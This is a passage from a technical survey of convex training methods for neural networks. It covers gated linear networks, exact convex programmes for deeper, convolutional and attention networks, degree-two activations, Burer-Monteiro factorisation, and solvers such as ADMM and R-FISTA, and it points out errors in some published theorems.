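- A first-layer neuron outputs log-odds of 5 if z₁ ≥ 0 and −5 otherwise.
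- A second-layer neuron multiplies this by 1 if z₂ ≥ 0 and by −1 otherwise, which gives the correct answer a probability of 99.3%.

But the first neuron is wrong half the time, so its average loss is about 2.5, compared with 0.69 for always predicting ½. Local learning therefore makes it predict ½, the second neuron receives nothing useful, and every neuron in the network ends up predicting ½. Unlike a network trained by backpropagation, a GLN cannot keep an intermediate result that is useless as a prediction but useful to the next layer, and in this sense it learns no features. In this example, giving a single neuron both gates would solve the problem, since each quadrant would have its own weights.

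The similarly named gated deep linear networks, which *Make Haste Slowly* uses to study ReLU training, also consist of linear pathways selected by gates. But gradient descent trains them on one overall loss, so each layer can adapt to the others and training is not convex.

### The regret guarantee

Convexity gives each neuron a guarantee for any sequence of examples, even one chosen by an adversary. Its regret is the total loss it suffers minus the loss it would have suffered with the best fixed table of weights for the inputs it received. With K inputs, n examples and a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t, Veness and colleagues prove that the regret is at most

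3bK √(2ᵐn) log(1/ε).

The regret per example therefore goes to zero. A neuron can copy any of its inputs by giving that input weight 1 and the others weight 0, so in the long run it does about as well as the best neuron in the layer below, or better.

At realistic sizes the bound is nearly uninformative. The largest digit classifier in the 2017 paper has neurons with K = 1,500, b = 200 and m = 6. For 60,000 images the bound exceeds one billion, while predicting ½ every time gives a total loss of about 41,600. The bound would not fall below the loss from constant prediction until the network had seen more than 50 trillion examples.

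There is a much tighter guarantee for choosing which neuron to use as the output. Neurons in lower layers usually predict better at first, and those in higher layers overtake them later. Veness and colleagues therefore average the predictions of all neurons, giving more weight to those that have been predicting well. With N neurons and n examples, the total loss of this average exceeds that of the best single neuron by at most log N + log n, which is about 19 for 3,001 neurons and 60,000 examples. This guarantee does not bound the loss of the best neuron itself.

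### The universality theorem

Veness and colleagues also prove that sufficiently large GLNs learn almost any function. Let f(z) be the true probability that the target is 1. The theorem assumes that:

- the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution (a Markov chain that settles into one is also enough, if the weights change ever more slowly);
- each neuron learns with a method whose average regret goes to zero;
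- the weights stay in a bounded set that lets a neuron copy any input and shift its prediction up or down.

As the number of examples grows, each neuron's predictions then converge to a fixed function. As depth increases, the average of this function over each gate region approaches the average of f over that region. The proof shows that any remaining difference would let the next layer lower its loss by a fixed amount, which cannot happen indefinitely.

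The network therefore learns f if the gates are rich enough that no other function has the same averages. Half-spaces meet this condition when the inputs have a probability density and the gates, taken over all layers, eventually include every half-space with rational coefficients. In the sign example, the gates z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 are too few. If the inputs lie in the square [−1, 1]², adding the gate z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1 would help, because the target is always 1 on that side.

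Veness and colleagues later wrote that the theorem shows gradient descent "will eventually find the best feasible approximation". This is too strong for a fixed network, as their own sign example shows. The theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many examples and layers, and gives no convergence rate. The 2021 version sketches an argument that L layers need on the order of L/δ² examples to come within δ of the best function that local learning can reach, but does not give a full proof.

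### Does capacity grow with size?

To test capacity in practice, Veness and colleagues measured how well GLNs memorise MNIST images with shuffled labels and images of pure noise. They kept the width at 128 neurons and varied the number of layers and gates. They compared the GLNs with a ReLU network that had as many weights as a GLN with four hyperplanes per neuron.

GLNs fitted more of the data as they gained layers or gates, and their capacity was comparable to the ReLU network's. That is a respectable result for local learning, especially since a GLN with four hyperplanes uses only one sixteenth of its weights on any one input. But memorising noise requires no useful features, so this experiment does not test the main weakness of GLNs.

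### Digits in one pass

For MNIST classification, Veness and colleagues trained ten GLNs, one per digit, each with layers of 1,500, 1,500 and 1 neurons and six hyperplanes per neuron. After seeing each training image once, the networks reached 98.1% test accuracy, or 98.3% if learning continued during testing. The 2019 paper reports 98% with 128 neurons per layer and four hyperplanes.

Both results use images straightened in preprocessing. Without straightening, the larger network's accuracy fell to 96.9%. Veness and colleagues write that the classifier contains no knowledge specific to images, but the straightening step does, so 96.9% is the fairer figure for a general method. They also chose the larger network's settings by a grid search, which takes many passes over the training data.

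They built a second system that assigns probabilities to whole black-and-white digit images, using one GLN per pixel. Its loss was 79.0 nats per image when it kept learning on the test images, and Veness and colleagues report 80.74 with the weights frozen. These were close to the best results of the time. But the gates were designed by hand for images, using features such as the distance to the nearest active pixel, and the 2017 paper reports that these gates improved performance significantly.

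### Resistance to forgetting

When an ordinary network learns a new task, it often loses its ability to solve earlier ones. In a GLN, examples from different tasks tend to select different weights, so learning one task does not change many of the weights used for another.

Veness and colleagues tested this by training networks on eight versions of MNIST in sequence, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They compared GLNs with a ReLU network trained with and without elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Unlike a GLN, EWC requires a signal when a new task begins. With one pass per task, the GLN both learned new tasks and retained old ones better than EWC. EWC did better only when it had ten passes.

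The comparison matched the number of neurons but not the number of weights. The ten GLNs each had layers of 100, 25 and 1 neurons, with 64 weight vectors per neuron. Together they had about 52 million weights, while the ReLU network had about one million. Some of the GLNs' advantage may therefore come from having about 50 times as many weights.

*Extending Gated Linear Networks for Continual Learning* (Munari, 2022) tested this independently and found that the result also depends on how the data are standardised. If the hyperplanes miss the region where the data lie, all examples select the same weights and the gates do nothing. GLNs forgot almost nothing when the standardisation statistics were computed from all tasks in advance, but considerably more when the statistics were updated as data arrived, which is the only option when future tasks are unknown. Munari replaced the hyperplanes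 with prototype points, so that each input selects the weights of its nearest prototype. This was less sensitive to standardisation, and a version that adds prototypes during training performed almost as well as one given the data in advance.

### Gaussian GLNs for regression

Budden, Marblestone and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Gated Linear Networks*, extended the method to real-valued targets. Each neuron now receives normal distributions with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ² and multiplies their densities, each raised to a power wᵢ ≥ 0. The result is again a normal distribution, with

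1/σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ/σᵢ² and μ = σ² Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ².

With weights 1 and 3, for instance, the distributions N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) combine to N(3, ¼).

The loss for a target y is log σ² + (y − μ)²/σ², up to constants. To see that it is convex in the weights, let S = Σᵢ wᵢ/σᵢ² and T = Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ/σᵢ², which are both linear in w. The loss then equals

−log S + y²S − 2yT + T²/S,

and every term is convex for S > 0. Because the weights cannot be negative, μ always lies between the smallest and largest input means. Each neuron therefore also receives constant distributions centred at the ends of the target range.

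Gaussian GLNs had a lower error than three probabilistic neural network methods on seven of nine standard regression data sets. Their error on protein structure data was 3.77, compared with 4.36 for the best of the other methods, but on yacht resistance data it was 3.76, compared with 1.01. On robot arm data, where the task is to predict seven joint torques from 21 measurements, their mean squared error was 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the largest version of TabNet, a network designed for tabular data. Budden and colleagues trained for 40 passes on the nine data sets and 2,000 on the robot data, rather than a single pass.

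### Costs, and how the method stands in 2026

Every additional hyperplane per neuron doubles the number of weights, although the time to evaluate the selected weights stays about the same. The MNIST classifier with 1,500 neurons in each of its two wide layers has about 2.2 billion weights and is trained on 60,000 images. Each weight vector is trained only on the examples for which the gating selects it, so finer gating leaves less data for each.

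The other limit is that the gates do not adapt to the task. Random hyperplanes group images by pixel-by-pixel similarity, so a tilted or shifted digit can select quite different weights. The gains from straightening the digits and from hand-made gates suggest that this matters even on MNIST. The image experiments in these papers all use handwritten digits, so they are not evidence that the networks would do well on photographs, where learned features matter much more.

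GLNs fit best where data arrive one at a time and the program has to act on what it has learned so far. In a contextual bandit problem, a program sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends only on that situation and action. *Online Learning in Contextual Bandits using Gated Linear Networks* (Sezener, Hutter and colleagues, 2020) uses the gates to estimate how often similar situations have occurred, and the program uses this estimate to decide when to explore. With this method, Gaussian GLNs had the best average rank among ten methods across three tasks, although a Bayesian linear method came first on two of the tasks.

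*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, October 2026), a review, still describes GLNs as strongly resilient to forgetting without any signal that the task has changed. However, it treats them as a possible component of a learning agent and points out that actions in bandit problems do not affect later situations. *CDRL* (2026), a reinforcement learning method modelled on the cerebellum, borrows only the fixed random hyperplanes. It uses them to strengthen or weaken signals inside a network, not to select weights for neurons that each solve a convex problem.

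## Deeper networks and other architectures

In gated linear networks, each neuron has its own training problem. The alternative is to keep a single training problem and change the network or its penalty so that the problem has an exact convex form. With two or more hidden layers, both the network and the penalty usually have to change.

### Weight decay at three layers

The two-layer reformulation works because weight decay, after balancing, penalizes each unit in proportion to its contribution. With a third layer, the penalty is no longer proportional. In a chain of three positive weights a, b and c, the size of the contribution is their product s, and the smallest possible value of the penalty ½(a² + b² + c²) for a given s is 1.5 s^(2/3). This is 0 at s = 0, about 3.8 at s = 4 and 6 at s = 8. The value at s = 4 is above 3, the average of the other two, so the penalty is not a convex function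 of the contribution.

Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Global Optimality Beyond Two Layers*, avoid this by penalising only the last two layers. Their network is a sum of K sub-networks that share no weights:

f(x) = Σₖ γₖ max(0, Σⱼ bₖⱼ max(0, uₖⱼ·x))

Each sub-network has m₁ units in its first hidden layer and one in its second. The penalty is (β/2) Σₖ (‖bₖ‖² + γₖ²), and the first-layer weights of each sub-network must satisfy Σⱼ ‖uₖⱼ‖² ≤ 1. After balancing, this penalty is again proportional to the contribution. By Carathéodory's theorem, n + 1 sub-networks are enough.

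In an ordinary three-layer network, by contrast, all second-layer units take input from the same first-layer units, and weight decay applies to every layer. Ergen and Pilanci note that ResNets, deep networks with shortcuts around some layers, are parallel networks in which some weights coincide or stay fixed. But the theorem assumes that all the weights can vary independently, so it does not cover training a ResNet.

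### The three-layer programme

Suppose we fix the pattern D₁ⱼ of each first-layer unit in a sub-network, the sign of each bⱼ, and the pattern D₂ of the second-layer unit. With wⱼ = |bⱼ|uⱼ, the second-layer unit's outputs on the training points are

D₂ Σⱼ ±D₁ⱼXwⱼ,

which is linear in the wⱼ. The conditions for producing these patterns are linear too: (2D₁ⱼ − I)Xwⱼ ≥ 0 for every j, and (2D₂ − I) Σⱼ ±D₁ⱼXwⱼ ≥ 0. From this, Ergen and Pilanci derive a group lasso with 4dm₁P₁P₂ variables and 4n(m₁ + 1)P₁P₂ inequalities, where P₁ and P₂ are the numbers of patterns in the first and second hidden layers.

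P₁ is the same as for a two-layer network. P₂ is far larger because it depends on the first layer. Each of the m₁ first-layer units has P₁ possible patterns and two possible signs, which gives (2P₁)^m₁ combinations. For each combination, the input to the second-layer unit is a linear function of m₁ weight vectors, so the effective data matrix can have rank m₁r instead of r. The second-layer unit can then have up to P(n, m₁r) patterns, so P₂ is at most (2P₁)^m₁ · P(n, m₁r).

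For a rank-2 data matrix of 300 points, the two-layer programme has 2,400 variables. With two inputs and three first-layer units per sub-network, the bound for the three-layer programme is about 10²⁴.

Ergen and Pilanci say that P₂ grows like n^(m₁r), but their own bound gives n^(2m₁r). In this example, using that bound raises the exponent of n in the solving time from 24 to 42, compared with 6 for two layers. Unlike in the two-layer programme, the width affects the exponent, because the m₁ units feed a common ReLU and must be treated together. Each further layer multiplies the exponent by another width. With rank 2 and two hidden layers of ten units each, Ergen and Pilanci's formula gives on the order of n²⁰⁰ patterns for a third hidden layer.

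### An error in the printed theorem

The theorem as printed does not describe three-layer networks, because it applies the second-layer condition to each wⱼ separately instead of to the signed sum. A vector with a minus sign can contribute only zero or a negative amount. Where the second-layer unit is on, the separate condition rules out negative amounts, and where it is off, D₂ removes the contribution, so these vectors have no effect. By the same reasoning, vectors with a plus sign pass through the second layer unchanged, so the programme reduces to the two-layer one.

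In a later paper, Ergen and Pilanci (2021), in *Path Regularization*, mention the separate conditions and conclude that a sub-network with one second-layer unit is only as expressive as a two-layer network. This is true of the printed programme but not of the sub-network. Consider

max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂)),

which has two first-layer units and one second-layer unit. Among the six points ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, 1), it equals 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at the others. No two-layer network without constant terms can fit these values, because f(x) − f(−x) would have to be linear, and the differences for the three pairs are 1, 0 and 0. The squared-error term of the printed programme is therefore at least 1/12, however small β is, while the three-layer network can fit the data exactly.

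Applying the condition to the sum fixes the programme. The fixed programme uses a separate group of m₁ vectors for each combination of patterns and signs, and the merging argument from the two-layer proof shows that this programme is exact.

### The duality gap

The two-layer proof showed that the best dual bound equals the optimal training loss. For deeper networks, there can be a gap between the two. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) calculates this gap for linear networks, which have no activation functions and multiply the input by matrices W₁, W₂ and so on.

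The duality gap already appears in a three-layer linear network that must return its two inputs unchanged, so that W₁W₂W₃ is the identity. Suppose the squared entries of W₁ sum to at most 1, the columns of W₂ have length at most 1, and the penalty is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W₃. The first layer must carry both inputs, so it can give each a weight of only 1/√2. The later layers must compensate, so the smallest penalty is 2√2 ≈ 2.83. With two parallel branches, each first layer can put all its weight on one input, and the total penalty is 2. The dual bound also holds for parallel networks, so it cannot exceed 2.

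With L layers and the same kind of constraints, the optimum of the standard network is (Σᵢ σᵢ^(2/L))^(L/2) and the dual bound is Σᵢ σᵢ, where σᵢ are the singular values of the smallest matrix that maps the inputs to the targets. By the formulas of Wang and colleagues, a standard network with three or more layers has no gap only if at most one singular value is non-zero, which is always the case when there is a single output. Wang and colleagues write that the optimum and the bound agree exactly when the singular values are equal, but the example has a gap even though both of its singular values are 1.

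For standard three-layer ReLU networks, they prove that there is no gap when the data have rank one and the network has one output, but leave the general case open.

Parallel networks of any depth, with or without ReLUs, have no duality gap if the penalty is suitable and there are enough branches. With c outputs, cn + 1 branches are enough. Ordinary weight decay is unsuitable for networks with more than two layers, because the total penalty on a branch with L layers and contribution s is (L/2)s^(2/L), which is not proportional to s. Wang and colleagues instead use a penalty of ½‖W‖^L on each layer, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This makes the total penalty on the branch (L/2)s. For L = 2, their penalty is the same as ordinary weight decay.

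The theorem shows that an equivalent convex problem exists, but not that it can be solved quickly. Checking a dual constraint requires maximising over all the weights of a deep branch, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult.

### Path regularisation

Another penalty that works at depth is path regularisation, which Ergen and Pilanci use for three-layer sub-networks with m₂ second-layer units. A path runs from the input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output, and the penalty combines the products of the weights along all paths:

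β Σₖ √(Σᵢⱼ ‖uₖᵢ‖² bₖᵢⱼ² γₖⱼ²)

For the chain of three weights, the penalty is βabc, so it doubles when the contribution doubles. The first-layer weights no longer need a separate limit.

The resulting convex programme correctly applies the second-layer condition to the sum and has separate variables for each of the 2^m₁ combinations of signs. The number m₂ affects the objective only by dividing β by √m₂. This is because a sub-network can spread the same function over m₂ identical second-layer units, which reduces the square root of the summed squares by the same factor. More sub-networks could therefore provide anything that extra second-layer units do.

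The convexity theorem for deeper networks therefore relies on path regularisation, which gives a different objective from the one people usually train with. This objective need not be worse. In image classification experiments with gradient-based training, Ergen and Pilanci found that weight decay converged faster but path regularisation reached higher test accuracy.

The paper also compares its convex programme with stochastic gradient descent on five data points with two features. With five sub-networks, the five gradient descent runs ended at objectives between 0.0027 and 0.0239, while the convex optimum was 0.0007. With 40 sub-networks, all the runs ended at 0.0008 or 0.0009. This matches the theory, in which the non-convex problem needs enough sub-networks to reach the convex optimum, but a test on five data points is weak evidence about larger problems.

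For data of full rank, the programme takes exponential time. Ergen and Pilanci propose to replace the data matrix with its best approximation of rank k, and they prove that this raises the optimum by at most a factor of

(1 + √(m₁m₂) Rσ/β)²,

where σ is the largest singular value left out and R limits how fast the loss can change with the network's outputs. They expect this factor to be close to 1 in practice because singular values often fall quickly. But in their image experiments, m₁ = 100, m₂ = 1 and β = 0.001. With R = 1, the factor is then below 2 only if σ is less than about 0.00004. Even at rank 1, their bound on the solving time would grow like n³⁰³, so the method is polynomial only in a formal sense for networks of this width.

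### Several outputs and the nuclear norm

Two-layer networks with other architectures keep ordinary weight decay, but the penalties in their convex reformulations apply to matrices. If a network has c outputs, each hidden unit j has a vector αⱼ of c output weights. With one output, this weight is either positive or negative, so two blocks per pattern are enough, but with several outputs αⱼ can point in any direction. The units with a given pattern contribute a matrix Z = Σⱼ uⱼαⱼᵀ, where uⱼ is the vector of input weights of unit j. The penalty on Z is the smallest value of Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖‖αⱼ‖ over all ways of writing Z as such a sum.

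For linear and gated ReLU networks, the uⱼ are unrestricted and this minimum is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of Z. It is easy to compute and favours matrices of low rank, which need few hidden units. In a ReLU network, each uⱼ must also lie in the cone of its pattern. Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Convex Neural Networks with Burer-Monteiro Factorization* that this constrained nuclear norm is NP-hard to compute. An earlier paper by Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2020) showed that training with several outputs is equivalent to a copositive programme, the type of problem that Prakhya and colleagues later used to avoid activation patterns.

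The same two penalties appear in convolutional and attention networks:

| Network | Unknowns | Penalty | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, c outputs | one d × c matrix | nuclear norm | polynomial |
| Gated ReLU, c outputs | one d × c matrix per gate | nuclear norm | number of gates |
| ReLU, c outputs | one d × c matrix per pattern | constrained nuclear norm | patterns and the norm |
| Linear convolution, K patches | one h × K matrix | nuclear norm | polynomial |
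| ReLU convolution, average pooling | one h × c matrix per pattern | constrained nuclear norm | patterns of nK patches, and the norm |
| Linear attention | one d² × dc matrix | nuclear norm | d³c entries |
| Gated ReLU attention | one d² × dc matrix per gate | nuclear norm | d³c entries per gate |
| ReLU attention | one d² × dc matrix per pattern | constrained nuclear norm | patterns of ns² rows, and the norm |

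### Convolutional networks

A filter in a convolutional network has h weights and is applied to K patches of the input. In the linear version that Pilanci and Ergen study, each filter uⱼ has a separate output weight αⱼₖ for each patch k. The output depends on the filters and output weights only through the sums zₖ = Σⱼ αⱼₖuⱼ. Training therefore becomes a regression with coefficients z₁, …, z_K and a nuclear norm penalty on the matrix that has these vectors as columns. The rank of this matrix is the number of filters the network needs.

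If the filter wraps around at the edges of the input, the penalty becomes even simpler. The Fourier transform turns the convolution of a filter with its output weights into a separate multiplication at each frequency. Weight decay then penalizes the absolute value of each product, so the problem is an ordinary lasso in which each coefficient corresponds to a frequency.

This argument requires filters as long as the input, a condition missing from Pilanci and Ergen's formula. For example, a filter with a single weight only rescales its output weights, so the correct penalty is their Euclidean length. For filters shorter than the input, the Fourier penalty is only a lower bound on the correct penalty.

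Networks with ReLU filters usually pool the filter outputs, for example by averaging them over all patches, and have one target per image instead of one per patch. Sahiner and colleagues give an exact programme for any linear pooling rule. Pooling does not change the number of activation patterns. With several outputs, the penalty is again the constrained nuclear norm. *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks* (Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2021) derives exact convex forms for ReLU networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training.

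### Attention blocks

Attention is the part of a transformer that lets different pieces of the input exchange information. The input is a matrix X with s rows, called tokens, each of which describes one piece, such as a patch of an image, by d numbers. An attention head computes

σ(XQKᵀXᵀ/√d) XV,

where Q, K and V are trainable matrices. The first factor contains a similarity score for each pair of tokens, and σ is normally the softmax function, which turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

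Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling Attention via Convex Duality*, merge QKᵀ into one matrix A, merge V with the output weights into another matrix B, and apply weight decay to A and B. In an ordinary transformer, weight decay applies to the four original matrices, so the product has four penalised factors and the same problem as the three-layer chain.

Whether a convex form is available depends on σ:

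- With softmax, the standard choice, Sahiner and colleagues call a direct convex analysis intractable and give no convex programme.
- With no activation function, the output depends only on products of an entry of A and an entry of B. Training is a nuclear norm problem in the matrix of all these products, and the equivalence is exact once there are min(d², dc) heads.
- With ReLU, the patterns record the signs of all s² similarity scores for each of the n inputs. Each score is linear in the d² entries of A, so the rank can be as high as d². The paper's bound on the number of patterns uses n where it should use ns².
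- With gated ReLU, the signs are fixed and the penalty is again the ordinary nuclear norm.

Sahiner and colleagues trained such blocks on top of a frozen, pre-trained image network to classify CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With d = 100 and c = 100, the matrix for linear attention has 100 million entries. The accuracies include:

| Block | Linear | Gated ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 66.4% | – |
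| Two-layer network | 66.0% | 73.1% |
| Attention | 73.8% | 74.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.1% | 80.2% |

The paper labels the right-hand column "ReLU", but Sahiner and colleagues used gated units because these have no cone constraints. The MLP-Mixer also combines tokens but has no similarity scores, so its better result suggests that combining tokens matters more here than attention. The comparison omits softmax attention, so it does not show how much accuracy is lost by replacing softmax to make the problem convex.

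### Degree-two activations

The number of patterns stops being a problem if the hidden units never switch. Bartan and Pilanci (2021), in *Neural Spectrahedra and Semidefinite Lifts*, consider two-layer networks with the activation function σ(z) = az² + bz + c. Their hidden weight vectors uⱼ have length 1, and the penalty is β Σⱼ |αⱼ|. The output is

f(x) = a x·Mx + b q·x + c s, with M = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼuⱼᵀ, q = Σⱼ αⱼuⱼ and s = Σⱼ αⱼ.

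It is linear in M, q and s, so it remains to find which values of these three a network can produce. For the units with positive αⱼ, let pⱼ = √αⱼ (uⱼ, 1) and Z = Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ. Z is a positive semidefinite (d + 1) × (d + 1) matrix whose blocks are these units' contributions to M, q and s. Because each uⱼ has length 1, the trace of the M block equals the corner entry, which is the contribution to s. A second matrix Z′ holds the corresponding blocks for the units with negative αⱼ.

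The convex programme minimises the loss plus β times the sum of the two corner entries, subject to these conditions. It is a semidefinite programme with two matrices of (d + 1)² entries each. For input dimension d = 10, the matrices have 242 entries in total, regardless of the number of data points.

To show that the programme is exact, Bartan and Pilanci recover a network from any solution:

1. Write Z as a sum of terms ppᵀ, for example from its eigenvectors. Split each p into its first d entries v and its last entry t. It corresponds to a hidden unit only if ‖v‖² = t².
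2. The differences ‖v‖² − t² add up to zero over all the terms. If one is positive, another must be negative.
3. Rotate these two vectors p and p′ into (p + ηp′)/√(1 + η²) and (p′ − ηp)/√(1 + η²). This leaves ppᵀ + p′p′ᵀ unchanged, and a suitable η makes the difference zero for the first new vector.
4. Turn that vector into a hidden unit with u = v/t and α = t², and repeat with the rest.

For one input and Z equal to the 2 × 2 identity matrix, the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with differences 1 and −1. Taking η = 1 gives (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, which correspond to two units with weights 1 and −1 and output weights of ½. Together they compute ax² + c, the function that Z represents. The number of units equals the rank of the matrix, so 2(d + 1) units are always enough for Z and Z′ together.

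The choice of penalty also affects whether training is tractable when σ(z) = z². Bartan and Pilanci prove that with ordinary weight decay, training is NP-hard at any width as β goes to zero. The proof uses phase retrieval, the problem of recovering a vector from the squares of linear measurements. The size s of a unit's contribution is proportional to |α|‖u‖², a product of three factors, so the smallest weight decay penalty for that size is again proportional to s^(2/3). Replacing the squares in the penalty with cubes makes it proportional to s and the problem solvable in polynomial time, as for a three-layer parallel network.

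The drawback is that the network can represent only quadratic functions of the input, however many hidden units it has. For example, two ReLU units exactly fit the targets |x| at the inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, but the best quadratic, about 0.34 + 0.43x², misses the target at 0 by 0.34. If the inputs contain no constant feature, the network cannot even represent every quadratic, because s always equals the sum of the diagonal entries of M.

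Bartan and Pilanci approximate the ReLU by 0.09z² + 0.5z + 0.47 for z between −5 and 5. At z = −10 the polynomial gives about 4.5 instead of 0, so it is unsuitable for large inputs. On three small classification data sets, the convex programme was still competitive with ReLU networks in accuracy and took less time.

Stacking layers would restore expressiveness, since each layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. Bartan and Pilanci cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained deep networks with the activation z + 0.1z². The networks reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and 76% on CIFAR-100, compared with 96% and 81% for ReLU. But the semidefinite programme covers only one hidden layer.

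### Burer-Monteiro factorisation

Matrix problems such as those for attention quickly become too large for standard convex solvers. Burer and Monteiro proposed a way around this for semidefinite programmes in 2003, and *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) lists many later uses for low-rank problems. The method replaces the unknown matrix Z with a product UVᵀ, where U and V have only m columns, and replaces the nuclear norm with ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²). The problem is no longer convex, but each step takes much less computation.

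Sahiner and colleagues apply this to the convex forms of neural networks. For a linear network, the result is the original training problem with m hidden units. For a gated ReLU network, each gate gets m units, and m = 1 gives the original network. For a ReLU network, the columns of U must also satisfy the cone constraints, so the factorised problem differs from ordinary ReLU training. The factorisation avoids computing the constrained nuclear norm, but it still has a pair of matrices for every activation pattern.

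The factorised problem has the same optimum as the convex one, and Sahiner and colleagues prove several conditions under which a solution is globally optimal:

- If m is at least the number of rows plus the number of columns of Z, every local minimum is global.
- If the loss is twice differentiable, a local minimum is also global whenever the matrix formed by stacking U on V has rank less than m.
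- For linear and gated networks, any stationary point is global if U and V have the largest rank that Z could have.

The first condition can require very wide networks, such as 20,000 heads for linear attention with 100 features and 100 outputs. Gradient descent can also stop at a saddle point, which is stationary but not a local minimum. Sahiner and colleagues report that this happened in some of their experiments, even with two-layer networks.

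They therefore also give a bound that applies to any stationary point. Let G be the gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to Z at that point. For linear and gated networks, the objective there exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction ‖G‖/β − 1, where ‖G‖ is the largest singular value of G (for a gated network, the largest over all gates). If ‖G‖ ≤ β, the point is optimal.

The first section's one-number problem, ½(w − 3)² + |w|, shows how this works. With w = uv, it becomes

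½(uv − 3)² + ½(u² + v²).

The point u = v = 0 is stationary, with objective 4.5. The gradient of the squared error with respect to w is −3 there, so by the bound, the objective is at most 200% above the optimum. It is actually 80% above the optimal value of 2.5. At u = v = √2, the gradient is −1 and the bound is zero, which proves that w = 2 is optimal.

For ReLU networks, computing the bound requires a maximisation over each pattern's cone, so it is practical only when the list of patterns is small or sampled. If the patterns are sampled, the bound applies only to the sampled programme.

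*Convex Distillation* (2024) compresses deep networks by replacing parts of a trained network with smaller gated blocks that reproduce their outputs. It cites the result that all local minima are global, but that result requires wide blocks, while compression calls for narrow ones.

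## Solvers, and what they have trained

Given a list of P activation patterns, training a two-layer ReLU network becomes a convex problem with 2dP variables. The solvers in this section differ mainly in the time and memory they need to approach its optimum. If the list is only a sample of the possible patterns, a guarantee of global convergence applies to the sampled problem, not the full one.

### Interior-point methods

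An interior-point method starts from a point that satisfies every inequality strictly and follows a path through the interior of the feasible set towards the optimum. It reaches high accuracy in few steps and without tuning, but solving the linear system in each step takes time of order d³P³.

Memory is often the first obstacle. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 pixel values, so 100 patterns give 614,400 variables. A dense matrix with that many rows and columns takes about 3 terabytes. In tests by Mishkin and colleagues, the commercial interior-point solver MOSEK frequently ran out of memory on much smaller problems, even with 32 GB, three times as much as the other methods had.

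### ADMM

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) splits a problem into parts that are easier to solve separately. Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi applied it to the ReLU programme in 2022. Stack all the blocks vᵢ and wᵢ into one vector u. Let Fu be the network's outputs on the training points, and let Gu list all the numbers that the cone constraints require to be non-negative. ADMM introduces a copy z of u to carry the penalty and a vector s ≥ 0 that has to equal Gu. It then repeats three steps:

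1. Choose u to minimise the squared error plus ρ/2 times the squared distances from u to z and from Gu to s. This means solving a linear system.
2. Shorten each block of u by β/ρ, or set it to zero if it is shorter than that, to get the new z. Set the negative entries of Gu to zero to get the new s.
3. Add the remaining differences u − z and Gu − s to running corrections, which shift the targets in the first two steps of the next round.

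The first step of each round takes as much work as a step of an interior-point method, because it solves a linear system with 2dP unknowns. For the squared error, the system's matrix is the same in every round, so it needs to be factorised only once. The second step takes time of order (n + d)P. If ADMM solves the linear system exactly in every round, it converges to the optimum of the sampled programme for any ρ > 0.

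### Accelerated gradient methods

Mishkin and colleagues avoid solving linear systems. For gated networks, whose convex form is a group lasso, they use the accelerated proximal gradient method FISTA. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the squared error and then shortens every block by β times the step size, setting any block shorter than that to zero. In the first section's one-number problem, ½(w − 3)² + |w|, a gradient step of size 1 leads from any w to 3, and shortening by 1 gives the optimum, 2. With many blocks the features overlap, so the method needs many iterations. FISTA uses momentum to reduce the number, computing each gradient at a point further along the direction of the last move.

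Let M = [D₁X, …, D_PX], and let L be the largest eigenvalue of MᵀM. If the optimal blocks are zᵢ, FISTA comes within ε of the optimal objective after at most

√(2L Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖² / ε)

iterations. To make the error 100 times smaller, it needs ten times as many iterations. Subgradient methods, the simplest choice for functions with kinks, need 10,000 times as many. One iteration takes on the order of ndP operations, and there is no need to store M, since its blocks are copies of X with some rows set to zero.

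FISTA worked poorly in practice with a fixed step size. Mishkin and colleagues developed a variant, R-FISTA, that searches for a suitable step size in each iteration, normalises the data, and restarts the momentum whenever it points in a bad direction.

The convex programme for ReLU networks also has cone constraints, which Mishkin and colleagues handle with an augmented Lagrangian method. It replaces the constraints with a penalty on violations, minimises the new objective with R-FISTA, increases the multipliers of the violated constraints, and repeats. A strong penalty reduces the number of rounds but makes each one harder to solve, so the method adjusts the penalty during the first round until the sum of squared violations lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The solutions approach the cones from outside. If the method stops early, some weight vectors are still slightly outside their cones, and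 the outputs of the ReLU network built from them differ slightly from those of the convex programme.

The alternative is to train a gated network and convert it by cone decomposition. On five small data sets, MOSEK took 38 to 150 seconds to find the shortest decompositions. Mishkin and colleagues also tried an approximate decomposition that R-FISTA can compute on a GPU. It was about 100 times faster and gave similar test accuracy.

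### Speed and accuracy on small data sets

Mishkin and colleagues tested their solvers on 73 data sets from the public UCI repository, using six strengths of weight decay for each, which gave 438 problems. They also trained the corresponding non-convex networks with Adam and SGD, counting only their best run on each problem out of seven step sizes and three random seeds.

In the gated case, R-FISTA solved half the problems about 100 times faster than Adam and SGD. In the ReLU case, the augmented Lagrangian method was also faster and solved 25% more problems than the best alternative. A problem counted as solved once the objective was at most twice the lowest value found by any method. The comparison therefore measures how fast each method finds a reasonable solution, which may differ from how fast it gets close to the optimum.

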